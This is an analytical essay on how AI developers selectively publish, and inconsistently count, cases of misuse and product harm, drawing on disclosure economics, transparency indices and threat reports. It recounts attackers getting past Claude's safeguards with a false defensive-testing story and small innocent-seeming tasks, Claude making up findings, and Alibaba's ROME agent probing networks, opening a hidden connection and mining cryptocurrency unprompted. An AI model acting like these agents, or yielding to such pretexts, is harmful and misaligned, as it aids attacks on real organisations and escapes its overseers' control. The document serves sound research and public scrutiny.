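# Selective Disclosure and Non-Comparability in AI Developers' Reports of Harm and Misuse

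## What AI developers publish about harm and misuse

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large AI models and offer them as chatbots, coding tools and paid services for other businesses. Some customers use these products for fraud, hacking or propaganda, and other people are harmed while using them in ordinary ways. Since early 2024, several developers have published case studies of hackers and propagandists whose accounts they closed, totals of banned accounts and, less often, estimates of harm among their own users.

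AI developers publish most of their information about harm and misuse voluntarily. Each company chooses which cases to describe, when to describe them and how to categorize them. This is a form of selective disclosure, in which a company publishes some true information about a matter and withholds other information about it. The figures are also hard to compare, because one company counts accounts while another counts networks of accounts, and because undetected misuse is hard to count.

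### Misuse and product harm

Misuse occurs when a customer or an intruder uses a model in breach of the developer's rules, for instance to write phishing emails. Product harm is injury linked to a model's ordinary operation, whether or not anyone broke a rule. In 2026 Joel Gavalas sued Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had drawn his 36-year-old son into a romantic relationship and driven him to suicide. Google responded that Gemini had made clear it was an AI and had referred the man to a crisis hotline many times. The case appears in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit grades leading AI companies on safety twice a year.

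The distinction between misuse and product harm matters because a developer can present itself as having stopped a misuser, but may be the defendant in a product-harm case.

Some events can be classed as both misuse and product harm. In early 2026 people used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real people. Researchers cited by the Future of Life Institute estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in under two weeks. xAI first treated the images as misuse, saying that anyone who prompted Grok for illegal content would face consequences. Eleven days later it announced technical limits on what the Grok account on X would edit, treating the images at least partly as a fault in the product. Three teenagers have since sued on the grounds that the product was at fault. Depending on who classifies them, these images could count as misuse,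 product harm, both or neither.

### Kinds of publication

In threat reports, developers publish case studies of misuse that they detected and stopped. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a typical case, in which APT27, a hacking group that Google links to China, used Gemini to speed up development of software for managing a fleet of devices. Google's analysts inferred that the software was meant to hide the origin of attacks, because its code routed traffic through three relays where an ordinary private network usually has one. Google does not report how many accounts or prompts were involved, or whether the relay network ever ran.

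Threat reports also differ in what they count as a case. Google draws on Gemini, its own research and the work of Mandiant, its incident-response business. One of its main findings concerns criminals who planned to exploit a software flaw unknown to the software's makers. Google has high confidence that an AI model helped them but does not believe it was Gemini. OpenAI defines its cases by its own usage policies. Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that since February 2024 the company had disrupted and reported over 40 networks that violated those policies. Adding Google's cases to OpenAI's would therefore mix misuse of particular products with AI-assisted crime in general.

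An enforcement count is the total number of actions a developer took, such as banning accounts. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub, a web page of regular statistics, that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. A count like this covers far more cases than a set of case studies, but with far less detail about each one.

Estimates of harm among users are rarer. OpenAI published data on mental health in an addendum to the GPT-5 system card, the safety document that accompanied the model's release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists mental health as a subject on which OpenAI discloses significantly more than Anthropic. In principle, such an estimate can give a rate across all users, which a collection of cases cannot, but its accuracy depends on how well the company's software recognises a person in distress.

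Developers sometimes also describe incidents caused by their own systems during development. Alibaba's researchers reported that ROME, an AI agent they were training through reinforcement learning, began probing internal networks without being instructed to. It also opened a hidden connection to an outside address and diverted computing capacity to mining cryptocurrency. The company's firewall detected this activity, which the research team had not noticed. A reporting scheme that covered only misuse and product harm would omit the episode, because no customer broke a rule and the researchers reported no injured users.

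Finally, the law requires some reports. Anthropic publishes one under the European Union's Digital Services Act, covering content moderation, enforcement and complaints for the Claude.ai features that fall under the Act. Laws in other places, including California and New York, require developers to report the most serious incidents to officials.

### From event to publication

A case of harm or misuse must pass through several steps before the public can read about it. First, the developer must be able to see some trace of the event. If the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) are free to download, people can run it on their own machines, where the developer can't see how they use it.

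Next, a person or an automated system has to notice the trace. OpenAI's GPT-4 system card, quoted by Wan and colleagues, described automated classifiers that flag suspect content, human reviewers who check the classifiers, and investigations of unusual traffic from business customers. The company could then warn, suspend or ban the user. Many cases presumably end at this stage, and this is when they are added to enforcement counts.

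For a threat report, analysts must also link accounts to one another, and to a known group if possible, and work out what the users were trying to do. The company then decides whether to tell anyone, such as the public, the police, a partner or its competitors. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have an agreement to share information on threats and vulnerabilities. The Forum confirmed in February 2026 that members had done so, but didn't say which firms or what kinds of incident were involved.

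The 2026 mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada shows that a developer can detect and investigate a case without publishing it. According to the Future of Life Institute, twelve OpenAI employees reportedly flagged the suspect's conversations as a sign of imminent risk and recommended telling the police, but the company allegedly rebuffed them. OpenAI banned the account eight months before the attack, but did not detect a second account the suspect opened. Eight people died. After the shooting, OpenAI apologized and explained that the first account had not met its threshold of a credible or imminent plan.

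A simple formula sums up the steps. Suppose that N cases occur in some period. The developer detects a share d of them, investigates a share i of the detected ones well enough to describe them, and publishes a share p of those. Then:

published cases = N × d × i × p

Suppose a hypothetical company has 10,000 cases of misuse, detects 20% of them, investigates 5% of those it detects, and publishes 10% of those it investigates. It would publish ten cases. A second company with 1,000 cases would also publish ten if it detected 50%, investigated 10% of those, and published 20% of the cases it investigated. Readers could not tell from the two reports that the first company had ten times as much misuse.

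Comparisons over time have the same problem, because the published number changes by the product of the changes in all four terms. If misuse of a company's systems halves while the company triples the share of cases it investigates, and the other two shares stay constant, it will publish 50% more cases than before (0.5 × 3 = 1.5). A reader who takes the published number as a measure of misuse would wrongly conclude that misuse had increased.

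The share of cases that developers publish also varies by type, which distorts the apparent mix of misuse as well as the total. Suppose 900 cases of fraud and 100 of espionage occur, and developers publish 1% of the fraud cases and 10% of the espionage cases. Readers would see nine cases of fraud and ten of espionage, so espionage would make up more than half of the published cases but only a tenth of the actual misuse.

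A company can ban an account without a full investigation and can count every ban, so an enforcement count is not limited to the cases it investigates and chooses to publish. But a rise in bans may reflect more misuse or better detection, and the count alone cannot show which. The count also includes users whom the company banned by mistake.

Outsiders usually know none of the four terms. Nobody knows N, because unnoticed misuse goes unrecorded. Without N, nobody can calculate d directly, but a developer could estimate it by planting test cases and counting how many its systems catch, or by having people read a random sample of conversations. Planted tests cover only the tricks the testers thought of, and the tricks change. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes actors who register accounts automatically and cycle through them, and who reach models through intermediaries that hide their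 identity.

The obstacle is different for i and p. A company can look up how many cases it detected, investigated and wrote up, and it could publish those numbers now. OpenAI's figure of over 40 networks includes only those it "disrupted and reported". To work out p, a reader would also need the number of networks it disrupted but did not report.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the broadest attempt by outside researchers to measure how much developers disclose. Wan and colleagues, from Stanford and other American universities, released its third edition in December 2025. The index lists 100 indicators, each a piece of information that a company should make public, and gives a company one point for each one it adequately discloses. Of these, 34 concern the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model, 30 concern the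 model and its release, and 36 concern what happens once people use it.

The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote their own reports, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. For six others, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, they compiled reports from public material, using an AI agent to help with the search. Two people scored every item independently and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions. The companies could then contest their scores or correct their disclosures, which raised the average score by about ten points.

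The mean score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The following results are for eight of the developers with the most widely used or most capable models, on the three groups of indicators closest to harm and misuse.

| Developer | Usage data (%) | Impact (%) | Monitoring after release (%) | Overall score (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
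| Anthropic | 60 | 29 | 57 | 46 |
| Google | 0 | 29 | 43 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 20 | 14 | 71 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Meta | 0 | 14 | 29 | 31 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| Mistral | 0 | 14 | 43 | 18 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Mean of all 13 companies | 25 | 29 | 43 | 41 |

The indicators behind these numbers cover less than their headings suggest. The seven under "impact" concern the products that use the model, the people, businesses and governments that use it, and its benefits. None covers injury. Under "monitoring", only one of the seven indicators concerns misuse incidents. The rest reward such things as bug bounties, feedback channels and protection for outside testers, so a company could score well there without publishing anything about misuse. No indicator covers OpenAI's mental-health data. The usage scores are more directly relevant to interpreting harm figures. No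 company gave detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model, so outsiders have little basis for converting a count of harms into a rate.

Another group of indicators covers acceptable-use policies, the rules against misuse. Anthropic was the only company to satisfy every indicator in the group, including one for enforcement statistics.

Part of the fall from the 2024 mean of 58 is due to a series break, meaning a change of method after which new figures no longer compare with old ones. The researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, kept nine unchanged, and scored four companies for the first time. There is better evidence that companies have become less open. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report dropped from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website. Some companies also withdrew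 particular disclosures. OpenAI's disclosures for the 2024 edition included the passage in the GPT-4 system card on how the company detects and bans people who misuse its models. The 2025 system card for its o3 model contains much less on this subject.

The December 2025 edition is the latest on the project's site. Citations of Wan and colleagues dated 2026 refer to the journal version of the same paper, not to a new round of scoring.

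### The Future of Life Institute's indicator

The Future of Life Institute examines incident reporting more directly in its summer 2026 index, which covers nine companies and 37 indicators, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. One indicator, "Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications", covers what companies have promised to report, to whom, and what they have published.

The indicator is one of ten in a domain called Information Sharing. A panel of experts grades only the domain as a whole, and each reviewer decides how to weigh the indicators. Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, Meta a D+, and the other five companies a D or D−. These grades also reflect matters such as lobbying and the publication of system prompts, so the evidence that the Institute gave its reviewers is more informative about this indicator than the grades are.

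In 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. By mid-2026, Anthropic had published one to comply with California law and the EU's AI Act. OpenAI told the Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any external body.

The following table combines the Institute's evidence with the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publications described above. "None listed" means the Institute's sheets on incidents name no such publication.

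| Developer | Threat reports | Enforcement totals | Other public accounts | Notifying authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Only within threat reports | Mental-health data on users; account of a GPT-4o update it withdrew as too flattering | No written policy |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes, every half-year | Report under the EU Digital Services Act; counts of child-safety reports | Framework for legally required notices |
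| Google | Yes, including cases without Gemini | None listed | None listed | Aims to inform governments if a model poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety |
| Microsoft | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| Meta | On its social platforms, not its frontier models | None listed for its models | Promise to update a preparedness report after a major incident | Summaries of risk from internal use, "as appropriate" |
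| xAI | None listed | None listed | Posts on limits to Grok's image editing | None listed |
| Mistral | None listed | None listed | Security advisory on a breach | None listed |
| Alibaba Cloud | None listed | None listed | Paper describing the ROME incident | Legal duty in China |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai | None listed | None listed | None listed | Legal duty in China |

The Chinese entries cover only what developers make public. The state may know a good deal more, because rules from 2023 require providers of generative AI to report unlawful content and misuse by users to the authorities. Microsoft's entry is blank because the company declined to take part in the transparency index and is not among the Institute's nine companies, so the blank does not show what it publishes.

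An entry of "none listed" is weak evidence that a company has published nothing. The Institute's sheet lists only one threat report for Google, from January 2025, although Google issued two more, in February and May 2026, before the Institute stopped collecting evidence. The sheet on incident reporting has no entries for Mistral, but another part of the index cites the advisory in which Mistral confirmed that attackers had breached it.

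## Selective disclosure and what silence means

To count as selective disclosure, a publication must be true and concern the company itself, and the company must have chosen what went into it and have the information it left out. The definition does not require an intention to mislead.

Selective disclosure differs from lying because the published part is true. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the difference with a one-ounce diamond. A seller who says it weighs at least half an ounce is telling the truth but withholding the exact weight, while one who says it weighs two ounces is lying. Similarly, a developer that had shut down 900 networks of fraudsters could truthfully write that it had shut down "more than 40".

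Honest incompleteness differs from selective disclosure because the company does not have the missing information. When OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge suspect's first account, it had not detected the second. A report written then that left out the second account would have been incomplete but not selective.

A developer may also withhold a victim's name, or a detail that would warn a suspect, to protect the victim or the investigation. That reason justifies withholding information only while publishing it would be dangerous. The developer can usually count the case in a total without naming the victim, and it can describe the case once the suspect is under arrest. If it also leaves the case out of the total, or never describes it later, protecting others no longer explains the omission, and the developer is disclosing selectively.

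A developer that publishes its ten most striking cases of misuse, and says that it picked them for that reason, is still disclosing selectively, because it chose true cases from a larger set. But knowing how it chose them lets the reader infer something about the cases it left out. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses a salesman who has N pieces of data about a product and a customer who can absorb only k of them. The salesman shows the k most favourable pieces, and the customer, who expects this, assumes that none of the others is more favourable than the weakest one shown. A reader of the ten cases can reason in the same way. If the developer ranked its cases by how much money the victims lost, and the victims in the tenth case lost $1 million, then no unpublished case involved a loss of more than $1 million.

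The reader still can't work out the total. If the developer had twelve cases, the two unpublished ones cost at most $2 million together. If it had 12,000, the other 11,990 could have cost up to about $12 billion. Unlike Milgrom's customer, a reader of a threat report usually doesn't know N. For the report to be informative about the whole, the developer would have to publish the number of cases and its rule for choosing which to include.

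### The unravelling argument

Under some conditions, a company would gain nothing from selective disclosure, because readers would assume the worst about whatever it left out. Economists call this result unravelling, and Grossman and Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. In the basic version of Grossman's model, a law that compels sellers to disclose adds nothing to a law against lying, because sellers disclose everything anyway.

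The argument rests on these premises:

- The seller knows the quality of the product, and buyers know that the seller knows it.
- The seller may be silent or vague but cannot lie, because anyone can check a statement afterwards for free.
- Disclosure costs the seller nothing.
- Everyone agrees which products are better, and buyers will pay more for those.
- Buyers ask themselves why a seller would hold something back.

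Grossman's example is a box that holds up to 100 apples. If the label reads "at least six", buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven apples could have charged more by printing "at least seven". If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to print the true number. Grossman's result holds even for a monopolist whose customers have never dealt with the firm before and never will again.

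In Milgrom's model, a salesman can conceal data but cannot misreport them. He ends up disclosing everything that matters to the purchase, as long as the customer responds sensibly to each report rather than deciding to ignore them all. Milgrom states that the customer must be able to verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". He intended such models to cover regulated firms and their regulators as well as shops.

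Suppose four AI developers, A, B, C and D, have misuse rates of 1, 2, 3 and 4 per 10,000 accounts. Readers know these are the four rates, but not which company has which. All the premises hold, so each company wants readers to believe its rate is low. Let *x* be a company's true rate and *s* the average rate readers expect of a silent company. A company gains by publishing whenever *x* < *s*.

| Silent companies | What readers expect of each (*s*) | Best silent company | Does it gain by publishing? |
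|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 2.5 | A, with a rate of 1 | Yes |
| B, C, D | 3 | B, with a rate of 2 | Yes |
| C, D | 3.5 | C, with a rate of 3 | Yes |
| D | 4 | D, with a rate of 4 | No difference |

While every company is silent, readers assume each has the average rate of 2.5. A publishes its rate of 1 to show that it is below average, which raises the rate readers assume for the others. This gives B more reason to publish, and C publishes after B. Readers then know D's rate even if D stays silent. The table shows this reasoning one step at a time, but rational readers could work through it before any company published.

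No AI developer publishes a misuse rate, so at least one premise of the four-company example must be wrong for AI developers. If all the premises held, developers would report misuse without being compelled to, and readers could safely infer from a developer's silence that its misuse rate was high.

### The cost of disclosing

*Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001) uses the term "discretionary-based disclosure" for accounting research on why managers withhold information. Verrecchia's 1983 model replaces the assumption that disclosure is free with a cost *c*, so a company publishes only when its news is good enough to justify that cost.

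In the four-company example, the condition for publishing becomes *x* + *c* < *s*. Suppose *c* is 0.75, so publishing hurts a company as much as if readers thought its rate 0.75 higher. A still publishes, because 1.75 is less than 2.5. That raises *s* to 3, and B publishes because 2.75 is less than 3. Now *s* is 3.5, but C stays silent because 3.75 is more than 3.5. The unravelling stops halfway, and readers cannot tell C from D.

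According to the summary of Verrecchia's work in *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson, 2001), the higher the cost of disclosure, the better news has to be before a company discloses it. More precise information lowers this threshold, because withholding a precise figure hurts a company more than withholding a vague one.

AI developers have reasons to stay silent about harm and misuse. Case studies take up analysts' time, may show attackers which behaviour gave them away, and may provide evidence to people suing the company. Any estimate of a misuse rate is also imprecise, because the developer does not know how much misuse it fails to detect.

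The risk of disclosure, however, depends on what the company publishes. Attackers could learn something useful from a detailed case study, but they would probably learn little from a total. Anthropic already publishes its total of banned accounts every six months. So this risk can explain why developers withhold their detection methods, but it is a weaker explanation for withholding the number of cases they investigated.

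Readers should draw a harsher conclusion from a large developer's silence than from a small one's. A large developer with a team of investigators can write up its findings fairly cheaply, whereas a small one would have to hire a team first.

### Companies that may not know

Managers often withhold information even when publishing it would not harm the business. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) tried to explain why they are reluctant to release information such as annual earnings forecasts, which would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. In Dye's model, outsiders cannot tell whether a manager has the information, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one who has no news.

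Suppose that each of the four developers has an even chance of having measured its misuse rate, and that publishing is free again. A and B publish if they have measured. C and D stay silent whether they have measured or not. A reader who looks at a single silent company, without knowing which it is, has to allow for the possibility that it is A or B and simply has no figure. The expected rate is then:

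*s* = (½ × 1 + ½ × 2 + 3 + 4) ÷ (½ + ½ + 1 + 1) ≈ 2.8

Readers expect a rate of 2.8 from a silent company. C's true rate is 3, so C looks better by not disclosing it. D benefits most from silence, because its true rate is 4. Readers can't assume that C and D are hiding bad rates, because some silent companies have not measured theirs.

This is probably the explanation for silence that fits AI developers best. Outsiders cannot know which companies have tried to measure their misuse rates.

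In Dye's model, chance determines whether a manager has the information, but an AI developer can choose how hard to look for misuse, and a firm that does not look has none to report. Imagine that D disbands its investigations team and truthfully announces that it knows of no organised misuse of its products. In the same month, A, which has a good team, publishes thirty cases. A careless reader would conclude that D's products are safer, even though D's misuse rate is four times A's.

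D has disclosed everything it knows, so it is not engaging in selective disclosure. If an auditor checked whether D had reported everything it knew, as Milgrom's argument requires, D would pass. To tell the two companies apart, the auditor would have to ask about effort, such as how many investigators each company has or what share of conversations it screens.

If readers penalise a company for the misuse it reports but not for the misuse it never looked for, they also give it an incentive to look less, since employing fewer investigators would both save money and improve its reputation.

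### Readers who trust silence

Unravelling also requires readers to draw a harsh conclusion from silence, and many people don't. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in laboratory experiments with a simple game. A sender with private information decides whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acts on either the information or the sender's silence. If the unravelling argument described people well, senders would disclose nearly everything.

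In the experiments, senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. The researchers also asked players to state their beliefs, and found that how much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act. Those expectations were right on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they had repeated feedback, so senders who withheld it were mostly responding correctly to their audience.

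The effect on the four developers depends on how trusting readers are. If readers still expect a rate of 2.5 from any silent company after A and B have published, C appears 0.5 better than it is and D appears 1.5 better. If readers are more suspicious and expect 3.25, C does better to publish its rate of 3, and only D benefits from staying silent.

Readers of AI developers' reports get very little of the feedback that the experiment points to. They almost never find out a company's true misuse rate, so they cannot learn whether their guesses were too generous. Occasionally a lawsuit or news story reveals something that a company knew and did not publish, as happened after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, but each such disclosure covers only one case. Regulators and security specialists may well be more suspicious than laboratory participants, but they also lack this feedback.

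A suspicious reader may also have no reason to act. Grossman's buyers pay less for a box with fewer apples because they want to eat the apples. But the person who loses money to a phishing email written with a chatbot is usually not a customer of the chatbot's developer. A business might believe that D has the highest misuse rate and still buy from D because its model is cheaper. Product harm is closer to Grossman's case, since the user is often the one who gets hurt. Customers will therefore probably press developers harder to disclose product harm than misuse, at least where they realise that they are at risk.

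### Disrupted threats as news

So far the example has used a misuse rate, where everyone agrees that lower is better. The cases in threat reports are harder to rank because a disrupted threat means that somebody used the product to do harm, which is bad, but also that the company noticed, which is good.

Milgrom defines one piece of news as more favourable than another if it leaves every reader with a higher opinion of the product, whatever they believed before. A count of disrupted networks does not meet this standard, because a high count, like a high number of bans, can result from either widespread misuse or good detection.

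Readers can rationally draw different conclusions from the same number, depending on what they already believe. Suppose a developer reports 60 disrupted networks rather than 20. A reader who believes that all developers attract about the same amount of misuse will take the higher number as a sign of better detection and think better of the company. A reader who believes that all developers are about equally good at detection will infer that the company has three times as much misuse.

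Unravelling begins when the best company publishes its figures to distinguish itself from the rest, which works only if readers can rank the figures from best to worst. Counts of disrupted threats undermine this first step because readers cannot tell whether the best company has the most cases or the fewest. Silence has no clear meaning either, since a company with nothing to report may have little misuse or poor detection.

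Despite this ambiguity, a developer has a reason to publish such cases if it expects the detection to impress most of its audience. It has less reason to publish an estimate of the misuse it failed to stop, which would clearly be bad news. Readers could therefore learn a lot about its successes from a long series of accurate reports and still be unable to estimate its failures.

### Threats to civil society in commercial reports

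Cybersecurity companies were publishing threat reports long before AI developers were, so there is a longer record to study. *A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2021) draws on 700 public reports on targeted digital attacks from 2009 to 2018. Commercial security firms wrote 629 of them and independent research centres wrote 71. The paper examines how much the commercial reports covered attacks on civil society, such as campaign groups, activists and journalists.

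These firms mainly describe attacks on other people, so their choices are not selective disclosure in the sense used here. The study is still useful evidence of how the overall picture changes when a publisher picks which true cases to describe.

| Attention to civil society | Commercial reports | Share of all 629 |
|---|---|---|
| Main focus | 22 | 3.5% |
| Secondary focus | 30 | 4.8% |
| Passing mention | 30 | 4.8% |
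| None | 547 | 87.0% |

Of the reports, 82 (13%) discussed a threat to civil society. This percentage alone does not prove that the firms neglected the subject, because nobody knows what share of real attacks had such targets, and it may also have been 13%.

The researchers' case study of APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence, allows a better comparison because some figures exist on whom the group attacked. In one phishing campaign associated with the group, 21% of the targets belonged to civil society, nearly as many as the 24% in government. In another, the security firm SecureWorks found that 36% of the targets belonged to civil society. Yet only 15 of the 57 commercial reports on APT28 mentioned civil society, and only two made it a priority. The comparison is rough because it sets a share of reports beside a share of targets, and many of the reports covered other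 campaigns. But if a fifth or a third of a group's targets are activists, journalists and the like, one would expect more than two reports in 57 to concentrate on them.

Another case suggests that firms sometimes had the relevant evidence and did not discuss it. In a 2018 report, the security firm Trend Micro said that a group called Tropic Trooper focused on government, healthcare, transport and high-tech industries. The report's technical data included an internet domain whose name referred to Tibetan news, a sign that Tibetan activists were targets, but Trend Micro's analysis did not mention them. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, later documented an attack by Tropic Trooper on a Tibetan organisation.

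Which states appeared responsible also depended on the publisher. When commercial reports attributed an attack on civil society to a state, they named China, Russia or Iran in 35 of 40 cases. The independent centres attributed six campaigns to those three countries and eleven to others, including Ethiopia, Mexico and Saudi Arabia. There was a similar gap in reporting on commercial spyware, the surveillance software that private companies sell to governments. Citizen Lab found spyware infrastructure in 12 countries in 2012 and 51 in 2018, but only eight of the 629 commercial reports tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets.

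Maschmeyer and his co-authors argue that a case is more likely to appear in a commercial report if it involves a novel technique, a prominent victim or a prominent attacker. Attacks on small campaign groups often involve none of these, because cheap and familiar methods are enough to get past weak defences. The groups also can't afford the firms' products.

The study calls for some caution. Deibert directs Citizen Lab, which produced much of the material that the researchers compared with the commercial reports. The researchers acknowledge that the independent centres have their own bias, since they set out to study civil society, and that the data cannot establish why firms left cases out. They conclude that the firms preferred certain kinds of threat and did not deliberately exclude another kind.

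The distortion came from the choice of cases and didn't require any false reports. It affected scholars and officials who relied on these reports in good faith for much of their picture of cyber conflict. The researchers think this helps explain why Russia's interference in the 2016 American election, which worked through leaks and social media, surprised so many scholars and officials.

AI developers could make the same kind of distortion easier to detect. A developer has records of all the misuse it has detected on its service, including cases too ordinary to write up. If it published a breakdown of all the detected cases by type of victim next to its case studies, readers could at least compare the two.

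## Publicity and policy motives for reporting disrupted threats

When a developer publishes a case of misuse, it admits that criminals or spies got some use out of its product. OpenAI and Anthropic do this regularly, mostly without any legal duty to do so. Critics say the companies publish these reports because they benefit from them.

The argument that companies report disrupted threats for publicity and policy influence has three premises. A threat report suggests that the model is powerful, since skilled attackers chose it. It presents the company as vigilant, since its staff caught them. And it describes a danger that seems to call for rules, which may be the rules the company already wanted. Jones (2025), in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic's marketing*, made the first two points the day after Anthropic published its best-known case. Jones took the hackers' use of Claude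 rather than a Chinese model such as DeepSeek as a sign of Anthropic's lead, and said that publishing the case let the company play "safety captain" to a young industry. Jones also cited research in which scandals damaged companies' images and vague or repeated disclosures made consumers sceptical, so this kind of publicity is risky. Jones's evidence that it works is that Anthropic's reputation had survived its disclosures and, in Jones's view, improved.

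None of the premises assumes that a developer made a false statement. A critic in the trade publication DRJ wrote that Anthropic consistently selects and frames real risks in ways that suit its commercial position, and that this, not lying, is the problem.

The developers give other reasons for publishing these reports. Anthropic writes in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it has a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse of its services. It also hopes to help other developers recognise similar patterns and to give governments and civil society a clearer view of new threats. Nimmo and colleagues, who investigate misuse at OpenAI, wrote in June 2025 that they share findings to strengthen defences across the internet.

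At least one developer has used a rival's report in this way. In October 2025, Nimmo and colleagues linked the people behind "A2Z", an operation that OpenAI had disrupted in 2024, to an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed in 2025. They credited Anthropic's timely and detailed reporting for the connection, which OpenAI could hardly have made from its own records.

A company can want publicity and also want to warn people, so a report that is good marketing may still be useful. It matters more whether the wish for publicity changed what the company included.

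### The GTG-1002 report

The best test case for this is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published on 13 November 2025. In mid-September, Anthropic detected a hacking group that it named GTG-1002 and attributed to the Chinese state. The group had built an attack system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and aimed it at about 30 organisations.

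The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were running defensive tests. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent. Claude scanned networks, wrote code to exploit weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to spies. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning to breaking in. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions and estimated that AI had done 80–90% of the tactical work. The company believed this was the first documented cyberattack carried out at scale largely without human intervention.

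| Subject | What Anthropic published | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | About 30, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies | Names, countries and the exact number of successful intrusions |
| Attackers | A Chinese state-sponsored group | The evidence for that attribution |
| Role of AI | 80–90% of tactical work | How it calculated the share |
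| Tools | Types, such as network scanners and password crackers | The names of the tools |
| Enforcement | It banned the accounts it identified | The number of accounts |
| Technical traces | None | Addresses, domains and file signatures |

Anthropic's figure of 80–90% for the AI's share of the work is hard to interpret because the company did not define a unit of work. It cited the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. It also gave timings for two examples. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to 20 minutes. People therefore did roughly 3–5% of the work by time in these examples (comparing the shortest times with each other and the longest with each other), which would put the AI's share above 90%. The human share would be much larger if measured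 by decisions, since people picked every target and authorised each escalation.

Anthropic also published a shorter post under the same title, which made the broader claim that AI had performed 80–90% of "the campaign", not just of its tactical work. The post originally gave the attack's speed as thousands of requests per second. The next day, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

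On the other hand, the full report includes details that someone seeking publicity would probably have left out. Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, such as passwords that did not work. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on free, standard tools. A false story about defensive testing was enough to get past Claude's safeguards, even though Anthropic trains Claude extensively to avoid harm.

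Retellings dropped some detail. Lee wrote in an article for the security-training organisation SANS, *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, that there were about 30 American targets, though Anthropic had said the targets were in several countries.

### The missing indicators

Security researchers complained most about the last row of the table, the missing indicators of compromise. Reports on hacking usually include these technical traces, such as the address of a computer the attackers used or the signature of a malicious file, so that defenders can search for them. If a company finds the same trace in its own logs, the same attackers have probably targeted it. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that without any indicators, other organisations could not tell whether GTG-1002 had attacked them too.

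The Stack, a technology news site, reported harsher reactions. One security consultant called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Another specialist, who writes as djnn, objected that little of it was verifiable and that it did not explain how an emergency response team could recognise an AI agent in its network. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quoted the researcher Daniel Card calling the affair a "marketing stunt". The Stack also recalled that in 2024 Anthropic's head of security had retreated from a claim that the company's Opus model could find complex vulnerabilities, after an outside researcher showed that the model had apparently invented both a bug and its fix.

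The omission has reasonable explanations. Anthropic notified the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, and may have given them the indicators privately. An investigation may still have been running. Signatures of the standard tools would have been of limited use because legitimate security testers run the same programs. But the attackers must have operated servers to receive data from the systems they probed, and the addresses of those servers would have been worth searching for. Anthropic did not explain in the report why it left the indicators out.

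Anthropic's September 2026 report does include indicators of compromise. For a network of fake dating apps, Anthropic listed web domains, an internet address, a backend server and the technical names of two apps. For a Russian espionage group, it named the malware and noted that two months earlier Microsoft had described the group's method of attack through hotel wifi, so readers can check the account against an outside source. Nobody outside the company knows whether the criticism prompted the change. The change makes it hard to argue that Anthropic only publishes what flatters it, but it came too late to help anyone looking for GTG-1002 in the autumn of 2025.

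The same report bears on a second doubt, whether AI had really done so much of the work. At the time, Arash Shaghaghi of the University of New South Wales argued in Information Age that fully autonomous attacks had not arrived, but that AI was already making human attackers much faster. By September 2026, Anthropic had found the methods of GTG-1002 in use among state services, criminal groups and lone individuals. In one theft, AI agents did nearly all the work of copying more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, from over 40 corporate customers, in about 34 hours. I think the critics who asked for evidence had a good complaint, but AI has since done what other critics thought it couldn't.

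### Forrester's defence

*AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem*, by the research and advisory firm Forrester, sides with the developers but makes a large concession about their reports: "It is marketing". Many businesses hesitate to adopt AI because they do not trust it. In a threat report, a developer tells these businesses that it noticed an attack, stopped it and added new safeguards.

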